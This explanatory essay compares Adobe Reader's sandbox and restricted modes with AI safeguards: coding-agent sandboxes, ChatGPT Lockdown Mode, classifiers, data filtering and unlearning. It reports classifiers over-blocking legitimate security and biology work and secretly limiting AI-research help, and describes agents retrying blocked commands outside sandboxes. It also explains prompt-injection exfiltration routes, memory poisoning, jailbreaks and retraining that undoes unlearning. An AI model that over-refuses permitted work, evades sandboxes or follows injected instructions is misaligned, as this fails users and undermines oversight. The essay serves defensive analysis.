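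Adobe's *Sandbox Protections*, the current guide for administrators, shows that these limits have gaps. The confined process can read PDFs the user has opened and files Reader needs to work, but it can also read any folder open to every user of the computer. Some searches across many files don't work under the limits. To run one, Reader asks the user for permission to let the confined process read all of the user's files until the program restarts. The JavaScript attack of 2025 and 2026 stole files from the latest version of Reader, so the sandbox doesn't protect everything a user might want to keep private.

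Protected Mode inconvenienced most users very little, but it caused compatibility problems. Soon after the release, a reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center reported that Protected Mode didn't work with part of a Symantec security product. Adobe's *Protected Mode troubleshooting* still warns that antivirus software can make Reader crash or fail to open. Administrators can write exceptions for plug-ins that the sandbox breaks.

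Acrobat, Adobe's paid program for editing PDFs, did not get Protected Mode until 2020. Dark Reading's *Adobe Releases PDF Protected Mode for Acrobat DC* reports that Adobe left it off by default there because it could break customers' policies and connections to other software. Ten years earlier, Arkin had given much the same reason for keeping the launch action.

### How long the sandbox withstood attacks

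When version 10 came out, Stevens told his readers not to become complacent about patching. But in 2011, Ullrich reported that Adobe planned to wait until its quarterly update of 14 June to patch a vulnerability in version 10, because the sandbox, Protected Mode, would stop the exploit. A commenter objected that not everyone could use Protected Mode, which was still buggy.

ACROS Security was ready to demonstrate an escape from the sandbox in early 2012. On 12 February 2013, the security company FireEye reported the first known escape by real attackers, which Threatpost called the first confirmed sandbox escape against Reader. The attackers emailed a PDF disguised as a visa application form for Turkey and used two vulnerabilities that Adobe had not known about. SecurityWeek described the targets as high-profile. Adobe (2013) confirmed the attacks on 13 February and released a patch on 20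 February.

The sandbox had therefore lasted almost 27 months without a known escape in a real attack. It held up much better than the launch denylist, which a researcher got past in one day. The attack of December 2011 also fits Arkin's argument about raising attackers' costs, since it targeted version 9, which had no sandbox.

But 27 months may overstate the sandbox's strength. Nobody can count the escapes that victims never noticed, and attackers had little reason to work on escaping the sandbox while so many people still used versions of Reader without one. Zeltser, in *Enterprises Won't Adopt Adobe Reader X Any Time Soon*, expected companies to take years to upgrade. He quoted the security company Zscaler, which had found Reader in 83% of company browsers and an outdated version in 56% of those.

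A second escape followed in late 2013, when attackers combined a flaw in Reader with one in Windows, according to Lemos (2013) in *Cyber-Attack Dodges Sandbox to Hit Adobe Reader, Windows XP*. Reader's sandbox depends on the operating system to enforce its limits, so an error in Windows can let an attacker out even if Adobe's code is sound. The attack worked on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Stevens had warned in 2010 that XP lacked a feature the sandbox needed for full protection.

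### Stricter settings for some users

Adobe also restricts what a PDF can do until someone trusts it. Adobe's *Enhanced Security* describes restrictions that have been on by default since versions 9.3 and 8.2. An untrusted document can't print without the user's knowledge, load external images or fetch content from a website other than its own. Reader also blocks scripts and data that arrive through certain form files. The user can lift a restriction through the yellow bar, either once or permanently.

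Enhanced Security causes problems mainly for organisations that distribute forms. If a form requests data from a server, fields the user has already filled in may go blank when the user agrees to trust the document. Adobe advises these organisations to leave Enhanced Security on and arrange for their forms to be trusted in advance.

Protected View is much stricter and fully qualifies as a restricted mode. Adobe calls it a "super-sandbox" in a summary for version 11, the first version of Reader to include it. Users can read, zoom and follow links, but can't print or save until they click to enable all features, which also adds the document to their list of trusted files.

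Protected View would have blocked the attack of February 2013, but Adobe had left it off by default. In Dark Reading's *Adobe Zero-Day Attack Bypasses Sandbox*, Eugene Kaspersky, the head of Kaspersky Lab, compared the feature to "car airbags that work only if owners flip a switch". Adobe still lists "Off" as the default, even though its guide for administrators says that casual users who open PDFs in insecure environments should have Protected View on all the time. Those users are unlikely to read that guide.

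The US Department of Defense chooses Adobe Reader's restrictions itself rather than leaving them to its users. STIG Viewer's *Adobe Acrobat Reader DC Continuous Track Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2021) lists 26 requirements for Reader on the department's computers, including installing the latest updates, blocking links to websites and disabling Adobe's cloud services.

| Setting | Adobe's default in Reader | US defence requirement |
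|---|---|---|
| Protected Mode | On | On |
| Enhanced Security | On | On |
| Protected View | Off | On for all files |
| Attachments other than PDF and FDF | Open in other programs, unless Adobe prohibits the type or the user refuses | Blocked |
| Adding trusted files and folders | Available to the user | Not available to the user |

Administrators apply these requirements through settings that users can't change. For Acrobat, STIG Viewer's *Adobe Acrobat Pro DC Continuous PDF file attachments must be blocked* (2021) requires the attachments checkbox to be both clear and greyed out. In 2010, worried users could clear this checkbox themselves. STIG Viewer's *Adobe Reader DC must enable Protected View* (2021) requires the strictest of the three options, which opens every file in Protected View, whoever sent it.

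None of the 26 requirements is to turn off JavaScript, but Protected View probably makes up for much of that omission because it disables every function not needed for viewing.

Few organisations would want all of these restrictions. NIST's *Adobe Acrobat Reader DC Continuous Track STIG* (2016), an entry in a US government catalogue of security checklists, warns that anyone who applies them without testing may lose functions they need. The Defense Department has administrators who can do that testing and a strong reason to accept the loss of some functions.

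### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents now have sandboxes that resemble Reader's. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold even if an attacker fully controls the model's reasoning. A sandbox also saves the user from approving every command, because commands that can't reach anything important can run without a prompt.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the strictest defaults of the three products below. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex's commands can change files only in the workspace and have no network access unless the user allows it. Some folders in the workspace are also read-only, including the one that holds the project's history. The version that runs on OpenAI's servers works in two phases. A setup phase can use the network and any passwords or keys the user has supplied. The software then deletes these secrets and normally cuts off the network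 before the agent starts work, so a hijacked agent can't leak them.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the user turns it on, commands can write only to the project's folder and a temporary folder. Their network traffic goes through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks each destination and prompts the user about new ones, much as Reader's broker handles requests from the confined process.

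| Product | Sandbox on from the start | Where confined code can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Reader | Yes | A few locations Reader needs; the broker handles the rest | Not limited by Protected Mode |
| Codex | Yes | The workspace and temporary folders | Off |
| Claude Code | No | The project's folder and a temporary folder | Approved sites only; a new site needs approval |
| Cursor | Yes, in the default mode | The workspace and temporary folders | Off |

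Anthropic explains that a coding agent needs limits on both file and network access. A hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys if it had no network limits, and it could alter the system to gain network access if it had no file limits. Reader's first sandbox had only one of these limits, so the expert in *Q&A* could describe a way to steal files from inside it.

Users can easily overestimate how much a sandbox covers. In Claude Code, it applies to commands but not to the agent's own tools for editing files and opening web pages, which follow separate permission rules. Anthropic also says that Claude Code has no sandbox when it runs directly on Windows. If the sandbox fails to start on another system, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed a setting. According to Cursor, commands on the user's allowlist skip its sandbox. A user who adds a command to avoid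 a prompt therefore also gives that command access to the whole computer.

Coding agents can also leave their sandboxes with permission, whereas the attackers who escaped Reader's sandbox in 2013 needed a second vulnerability. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside with approval from the user or, in auto mode, from the automated reviewer. Codex and Cursor can request permission to go beyond their limits too. An attacker who controls the agent may need only one careless approval, and most people in Anthropic's test approved a plainly dangerous command.

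These exits exist because many projects have to download libraries and some common development tools don't work in a sandbox. Cursor found in its own tests that agents kept retrying a blocked command without asking for wider permissions. Anthropic lets users and administrators turn on a strict mode in which Claude can't retry a command outside the sandbox. This mode probably suits projects whose needs are already known, since someone can approve the necessary sites and folders in advance.

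Data can still leave through an approved site. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any site on the allowlist, and its older guide specifically warns about broad domains such as github.com, where an attacker can also have an account. Copilot Chat leaked private code through GitHub's own image server for a similar reason. Cursor lets users limit the agent to sites they have listed themselves, excluding Cursor's defaults.

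OpenAI applies stricter rules to its own staff's use of Codex than to its customers'. Staff must run Codex in a sandbox, where it can connect to expected destinations, must ask before connecting to unfamiliar ones, and can read web pages only from a stored copy.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

ChatGPT has an optional restricted mode, Lockdown Mode, that resembles Protected View. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for organisations, including businesses, universities and health providers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that it is meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people don't need it. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to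 block data theft* reports that this included free accounts.

The purpose is to prevent data exfiltration, so OpenAI chose features that can contact the outside world. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these changes:

- ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, and search results may be old or missing.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.
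- Deep Research, the feature that Radware attacked with ShadowLeak, is off.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user, is off.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't use the network, even with the user's approval.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can work on files that the user uploads.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also stops ChatGPT from accessing connected services live or making changes in them when doing so would conflict with the mode's protections. ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features don't work at all.

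Lockdown Mode uses stored web pages because merely opening a live page can leak data. Suppose a hidden instruction makes ChatGPT put a customer's name into a web address and open it. The request carries the name to the attacker's server, even if the page doesn't exist. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT looks for the page in OpenAI's own collection instead, so no request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker receives nothing.

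OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning they work the same way every time and don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The fix for ShadowLeak was a rule about web addresses that still left a way to leak data. Allowing no live requests is a big improvement because it leaves no such rule for an attacker to work around.

Lockdown Mode comes close to removing the last of Willison's three ingredients, a way to communicate with the outside. ChatGPT can still have private data and read text from strangers, so a user can upload a confidential contract and ask about it, but can't expect a reliable answer about this morning's news on the other party.

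### What administrators can turn back on

In workspaces with an administrator, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every connected app, such as email or a customer database. The administrator decides which apps members may use and which actions each app may perform. Lockdown Mode still blocks a restricted feature if a member has another role that permits it.

OpenAI gives administrators a rough ranking of the risks. It advises against using any untrusted app, and against letting even a trusted app write data where an outsider might see the result, such as in a public comment. Writing can be acceptable if only trusted people will see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky because it changes nothing, though it can supply the private data that an attacker wants to steal.

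Administrators may misjudge an app's risk because it is hard to know who will see its output. Copilot Cowork's emails to the user's own inbox, for example, seemed private but could leak files. The protection Lockdown Mode provides therefore depends on which apps an administrator permits, and it may vary widely between organisations.

### What Lockdown Mode does not stop

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still follow instructions hidden in an uploaded file or in the stored copy of a web page, and these can make its answer wrong. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to check the figures in a supplier's document would have no extra protection against an attack like Måløy's, which changed the numbers but sent no data out.

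Memory also stays on unless the user or an administrator turns it off separately, so it may still contain instructions planted by an attack like ZombieAgent. Lockdown Mode should block most of the ways such instructions could send data out, but it doesn't remove them. According to the help page, users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and an instruction already in memory might then be able to send data out.

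ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on has to configure the coding agent separately. OpenAI acknowledges that data may still escape through permitted apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

### The "Elevated Risk" labels

On the same day in February, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for features whose risks the industry has not yet fully dealt with. A short list of network-related features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex now carries it. In Codex, for example, the label appears beside the setting that gives the agent internet access. The settings page explains what the change does, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Codex's documentation also puts the label on the option to run without a sandbox or approvals.

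The label appears when someone is choosing a setting, which is a better time for a warning than the middle of a task. The user sees it rarely and has a decision to make, while a person approving their fiftieth command mostly wants to get on with the work. But the label does nothing after the user accepts the risk, and a user who never opens the settings page may not see the explanation.

OpenAI says it will remove a label once it decides that better security has made the feature safe enough for general use, but its announcement gives no threshold. A published attack rate, measured by outsiders, would help users tell whether the company removed a label because the feature had become safer or because it had become more comfortable with the risk.

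### Should the protection be optional?

The argument for letting users choose is strong. Lockdown Mode removes much of what people pay for, and someone planning a holiday loses more from old search results than they probably would to an attacker. If OpenAI imposed the mode on everyone, many users would turn it off or switch to a less careful competitor. Leaving it optional also lets OpenAI make the restrictions severe. Adobe could make Protected View read-only because people who needed to print or fill in forms didn't have to use it.

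The objection to an optional restricted mode is that the people most at risk may never turn it on. They have to know that prompt injection exists, realize that it could affect them and find the setting before an attack. The 2013 attack is good evidence of this. Adobe had a working defense in the current version of Reader, but it protected recipients of the visa form only if they or an administrator had already turned it on.

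Administrators can solve much of this problem inside organisations. An executive doesn't have to understand prompt injection if the security team assigns the Lockdown Mode role, just as a Defense Department employee doesn't have to know about Protected View. A journalist or lawyer with a personal account has no administrator to turn the mode on. The Next Web argues that the trade-off is worth making for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, a far larger group than the executives and security teams OpenAI had in mind in February.

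OpenAI and Adobe don't seem to have published figures on how many people use Lockdown Mode and Protected View, and there are no obvious independent figures for Lockdown Mode. Without usage figures, nobody outside the companies can say how much protection these modes provide in practice. Many Claude Code users go to great lengths to avoid approval prompts, which is a discouraging sign for adoption. People do change security settings to save themselves trouble, but turning on Lockdown Mode means accepting trouble in return for protection they may never notice.

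A vendor can impose some restrictions on everyone and leave others optional. Adobe turned on Protected Mode for everyone because it caused most people little disruption, and kept the much more disruptive Protected View as an option. OpenAI could likewise make the less disruptive parts of Lockdown Mode the default, or switch to stored web pages automatically when a conversation contains private data from a connected inbox. The user could still ask for live pages, but would have to do so knowingly.

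OpenAI already restricts its coding agent, Codex, in a similar way. Codex searches stored web pages by default, and developers who want live results have to turn them on. OpenAI says this default reduces the agent's exposure to malicious instructions on live pages. It suits programmers better than most ChatGPT users, because documentation changes more slowly than news or prices.

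## Risky skills that lie in the model itself

Lockdown Mode and sandboxes limit what an AI tool can access, but they don't remove skills from its model. A model without a command line can still write a harmful command for the user to copy and run elsewhere. Removing the command line only adds a manual step for a user who wants to cause harm.

### When the user is the attacker

In the attacks on Reader, the user was the victim. A user can also misuse a skilled model to harm others, for example by breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon.

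Most of Adobe's responses are useless against misuse because they work only if the user wants to be safe. Someone who wants a working attack will click through any warning and never turn on an optional restricted mode. A sandbox doesn't help either if the harmful output is text the user can take elsewhere.

Adobe could let companies turn the launch action back on because those companies bore most of the risk. A person who unlocks a model's hacking skills puts strangers at risk, so the vendor has a much weaker case for leaving the decision to the user.

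The closest parallel in Reader's history is Metasploit, which gave ready-made attacks to people with little skill. A model that writes new exploits for anyone who asks would go further and undermine Brad Arkin's strategy of making exploits harder to write.

### Five ways to withhold a skill

Developers have five main methods:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model keeps the skill.
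- Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, and block or redirect those that look dangerous. They don't change the model at all.
- Data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before training, so that the model doesn't learn it.
- Unlearning is further training that tries to make a model lose something it has already learned.
- Vetted access gives the less restricted model only to approved people or organisations.

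Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* why refusals and classifiers are fragile. Users can get past refusals with jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a model into answering, and anyone who can train the model further can train the refusals away. Classifiers protect a model only while its developer controls access to it, and people have also found jailbreaks for them that take few resources. Only filtering and unlearning try to remove the skill from the model itself, much as Adobe could have deleted a feature's code.

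### Leaving a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They wanted models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

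The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of threat-related biology, in which they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, over ten times more than models protected by the other methods tested.

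This is a strong result, but each retraining attempt took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A well-funded group could retrain the model for much longer.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question. Another method, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling how a trained model processes harmful material. But none of the defenses worked when the researchers combined retraining with supplied passages.

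Filtering out whole documents also discards harmless text, since a news article may contain only one medical sentence. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse at biology, the most closely related subject, but not noticeably worse at other subjects. The best of them predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

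### Why unlearning often fails

Unlearning would be more convenient because a developer could apply it to a finished model, but the removed skill tends to come back. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, a 2026 paper on a new unlearning method, 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of a model's score on a test of hazardous biology. None of the methods tested resisted attacks that used further training. With the older methods, even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored the original score.

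*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that ten unrelated examples brought back most of a model's hazardous abilities after unlearning, probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods and proposes one that holds up better on a cybersecurity test.

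In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared filtering and unlearning directly, again with medicine as the stand-in. They also tried a new method called suppression, in which they filtered the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that trained the model to predict medical documents worse. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. Higher error means a model gives the correct answers less probability than an unfiltered model does. The last column shows how much medical text it took for each model to match the unfiltered one at predicting medical articles.

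| Method | Added error, medical questions | Added error, biology questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

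Retraining undid the unlearning with less than a tenth as much text as it took to undo the training with suppression. A developer who tested the models only before retraining would choose the wrong method, because at that point the unlearned model is the worst of the four at medicine and so looks the safest.

Suppression also became harder to undo as the models grew. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. These figures can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because that paper tested knowledge of particular facts rather than the ability to predict medical articles.

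Some evidence suggests that unlearning can last. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attempt to retrain the model. Retraining could reverse only the losses that came after the model's other skills had declined by 0.1%. If this holds for larger models, many earlier methods may have failed because they were too crude.

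A developer that never releases its model has an easier task. It can let customers train the model through its own service and reapply the unlearning each time. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* describes reapplying it as needing little compute.

All these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and topics with a fairly clear vocabulary. Hacking is probably harder to filter out, because finding a vulnerability is similar to ordinary debugging. A model that had never read about security errors might also make more of them in the code it writes.

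### One model with two sets of limits

Anthropic has kept the risky skills in its most capable model and restricted who can use them. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through one of two verification programs.

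Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers block most biology research, exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses). In most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model answers the blocked requests instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. In Fable 5.1, the same switch to Opus 4.8 let prompt injections through.

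The withheld skills are valuable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety tests, quotes results from trials with biology experts. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. But the work was far from ready to use, as no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

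Data filtering would have kept these skills from the approved scientists too, unless Anthropic trained a second model for them. As a compromise, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the dangerous knowledge out of the model and letting it consult a restricted database when it works for trusted users. The capability would then depend on a connection that the vendor can cut, much as Adobe could unbundle Flash. This approach would suit facts about pathogens better than a skill such as writing exploits.

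Anthropic already offers something similar for security work. Its enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification program, but only through Claude Security, a defensive product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs.

OpenAI also restricts access by user. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

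Classifiers can make misuse considerably harder. Anthropic tested the original Fable 5 with an attacking program that had 400 turns and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reports that the program succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic ones.

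### Experts whom the safeguards blocked

Anthropic designs its classifiers to block some harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that useful and harmful research can look the same. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm could claim to be doing similar drug research. Anthropic decided to release the model with a very broad classifier and narrow it later, because waiting for a better one would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

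Security professionals ran into the limits immediately. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response (dealing with a break-in after it happens) and basic forensics. These are defensive tasks, so his experience suggests that the classifier was reacting to the subject of cybersecurity more than to signs of bad intent.

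Anthropic said its safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on mistaken ones. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits. A biologist in June, however, would have found Fable 5 nearly useless for work.

Outsiders can measure mistaken blocks by asking harmless exam questions and counting the refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* does this with Opus 4.8 as a control, but warns that its rates describe the classifier only at the time of testing, since Anthropic can retune it at any time without changing the model.

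Anthropic has since retuned it several times:

- In August 2026 it cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and education questions.
- In September, with Fable 5.1, it cut cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this to a change of policy, which allowed users to look for vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them.
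- In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1.

If the two cybersecurity reductions are comparable, Fable now blocks about a sixth as much security work as it did in June. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Many of the original blocks therefore seem to have been unnecessary, but the figures don't show how many of the remaining ones are.

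Better classifiers won't help professionals whose work is dual-use, meaning it could serve good or harmful ends. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It responded by offering vetted access, but in September only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since expanded both of its vetted-access programs. Researchers outside large institutions may still find it hard to qualify, even if their work is harmless.

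AI researchers complained that Fable 5 also limited its help with developing advanced language models, and at first gave users no notice when it did. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected 0.03% of traffic. It later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Researchers had good reason to object to the secrecy. Someone who gets a poor answer from a secretly limited model may conclude that their idea was bad or that the model can't do the task. Adobe's 2010 message about a "system administrator" confused home users, but at least they knew that Reader had blocked something.

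### Safeguards for cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced new limits on another skill. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards will cover internal models as well as commercial ones, so they go further than Fable's limits on its customers. The companies have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods.

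Data filtering would be a poor way to remove a model's code-breaking skill. The weaknesses that code-breakers exploit are in the underlying mathematics, and a model that is good at mathematics might rediscover them without having read about code-breaking. To remove the skill, a developer might have to remove much of what makes the model useful to scientists and engineers.

The lasting remedy is to replace the weak cryptography. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The companies' safeguards only have to work until enough other organisations have switched too. But, as the companies acknowledge, "American labs are not the only research labs", and others may find the same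 weaknesses before then.

### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers and vetted access don't work on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Users can run it without classifiers and train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Adobe had a similar problem with people who kept old versions of Reader, but those users mostly endangered themselves.

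In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If the gap is still about that size, Fable's limits keep a skill from the public for perhaps a year. People can also copy a closed model's skills through distillation, which means collecting its answers, often through thousands of fake accounts, and training another model on them. Anthropic has made this harder, partly because the new model may have no safeguards.

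A year's delay helps a lot if defenders use it. Mozilla has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find bugs in its Firefox browser, and its engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. An attacker who gets a similar model next year will have fewer bugs to find. The delay is less useful in biology, because nobody can protect the public from a new pathogen by sending out a patch.

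Filtering training data is the best option for a developer that wants to publish its model, because every copy will lack the removed knowledge. Some developers of biology models already do this. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that retraining Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities. Filtering therefore won't stop a group that has the data and knows how to use it, but it should stop many people who could download a model but not retrain one. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

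## What removal costs users and how attackers adapt

In 2010 Brad Arkin said that customers had built workflows on the launch action, but he never said how many. In a 2021 study, Müller and colleagues attacked 28 PDF programs and also provided a partial measure of use by counting how often public PDFs contain the launch action and six other sensitive actions.

### How 28 programs handled the launch action

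For this test, the researchers left every product on its default settings and opened a PDF that tried to start a program embedded in it.

| What the product did | Number of products |
|---|---|
| Started the program without asking | 6 |
| Started it without a warning once the user clicked in the document | 4 |
| Asked the user first | 5 |
| Refused to start programs (Acrobat Reader and Acrobat Pro) | 2 |
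| Did not support the launch action by default | 11 |

So eleven products already ran without the launch action unless someone switched it on. PDF Architect 6 failed the test, but version 7 no longer supported the action.

The Daily Swig's *Windows PDF viewers less secure than browser, macOS, Linux counterparts* quotes Jens Müller, who was surprised by how many developers had followed the PDF specification without correctly asking the user for confirmation. Foxit had cited the same specification in 2010 as a reason to keep the action.

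Many products blocked some routes to a harmful result and missed others. In 2018, other researchers showed that a PDF could make Windows send a scrambled version of the user's password to an attacker's server. Foxit fixed this, apparently by blocking the one action used in the demonstration. Müller and colleagues got the same result from Foxit's products in four other ways. They found that 12 of the 18 Windows programs leaked the scrambled password.

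They also got 17 of the 28 products to contact an outside server as soon as the document opened. Eleven did so through form submission, nine through a web link that opened by itself and seven through JavaScript, and some did so in more than one way. A vendor that blocked only the automatic web links would have closed one of these three routes.

Safari and Edge were the only products to pass every test. In effect, they used an allowlist, blocking every route to a file or an address except a web link that the user clicks.

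### How many documents each removal would touch

The researchers searched 294,586 public PDFs for seven of the eight sensitive actions. They found the launch action in 0.18% of them, form submission in 0.02% and web links in 15.82%. The last column gives the counts per 100,000 documents.

| Action removed | Documents containing it | Documents affected per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a form | 64 | 22 |
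| Launch action | 532 | 181 |
| Jumping to another PDF file | 693 | 235 |
| Following an article from one section to the next | 4,416 | 1,499 |
| Opening a web link | 46,612 | 15,823 |

The other two actions, importing form data and jumping to an embedded PDF, did not appear. Removing every action on the list except web links would affect at most 1,937 documents in 100,000. Most of those would still be readable, since losing an action doesn't stop the page from displaying.

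The count does not include the eighth action, JavaScript. A figure for JavaScript would be the most useful, because Adobe has left it on for years and attackers have used it repeatedly.

Müller and colleagues conclude that PDF programs should drop the launch action or at least turn it off by default. But VirusTotal had classified none of the 532 documents containing the action as malicious, so although it is rare, it probably has some legitimate users.

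The sample also could not include the workflows Arkin had in mind. The researchers started from a list of the million most popular internet domains, looked up links to PDFs in the Internet Archive, and downloaded the files from the live websites. This method would miss a factory maintenance manual that opens a parts list on a shared drive, because nobody would publish a manual whose link fails for anyone outside the company. It would also miss forms that a bank or hospital shows only after a customer logs in.

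The 0.02% figure for form submission is also a share of documents, not people. A tax form that a million people fill in counts once, as does a brochure that nobody reads, so the figure may greatly understate how many people would notice if form submission were removed.

The figures are a good reason to turn off the launch action for people who mostly read PDFs from the web. They don't refute Arkin, because his customers were companies. Adobe could have settled the question by measuring how many of its users triggered a launch in a typical month, and in which organisations.

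### AutoRun on Windows

Unlike Adobe, Microsoft published figures from before and after it turned off a popular feature, AutoRun, which could start a program when someone plugged in a USB drive or inserted a disc. AutoRun made software easier to install, but malware such as the Conficker worm also used it to spread.

Like the launch action, AutoRun was a dangerous feature rather than a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update* (Shostack, 2011) explains that the company would not call its change to AutoRun a security update because the feature worked as designed.

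Microsoft announced in April 2009 that it would restrict AutoRun, and it built the change into Windows 7. In November 2009 it released an update for older versions that users had to find themselves, and in February 2011 it began distributing that update through Windows Update. The change limited AutoRun to CDs and DVDs (Microsoft, 2009), so Windows no longer offered to run programs from flash drives (Computerworld, *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%*).

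By May 2011, infections per scanned computer were 59% below their 2010 level on Windows XP and 74% below it on Vista, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the Autorun change than in the three months before.

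A breakdown by version gives some idea of the cause. The percentages come from l33tdawg's *Autorun infections drop by over one million after Microsoft security update* (2011), and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* identifies the two versions without a clear decline.

| Windows version | Situation in February 2011 | Infections, January to May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 3 | Offered the update | Down 62% |
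| Vista Service Pack 1 | Offered the update | Down 68% |
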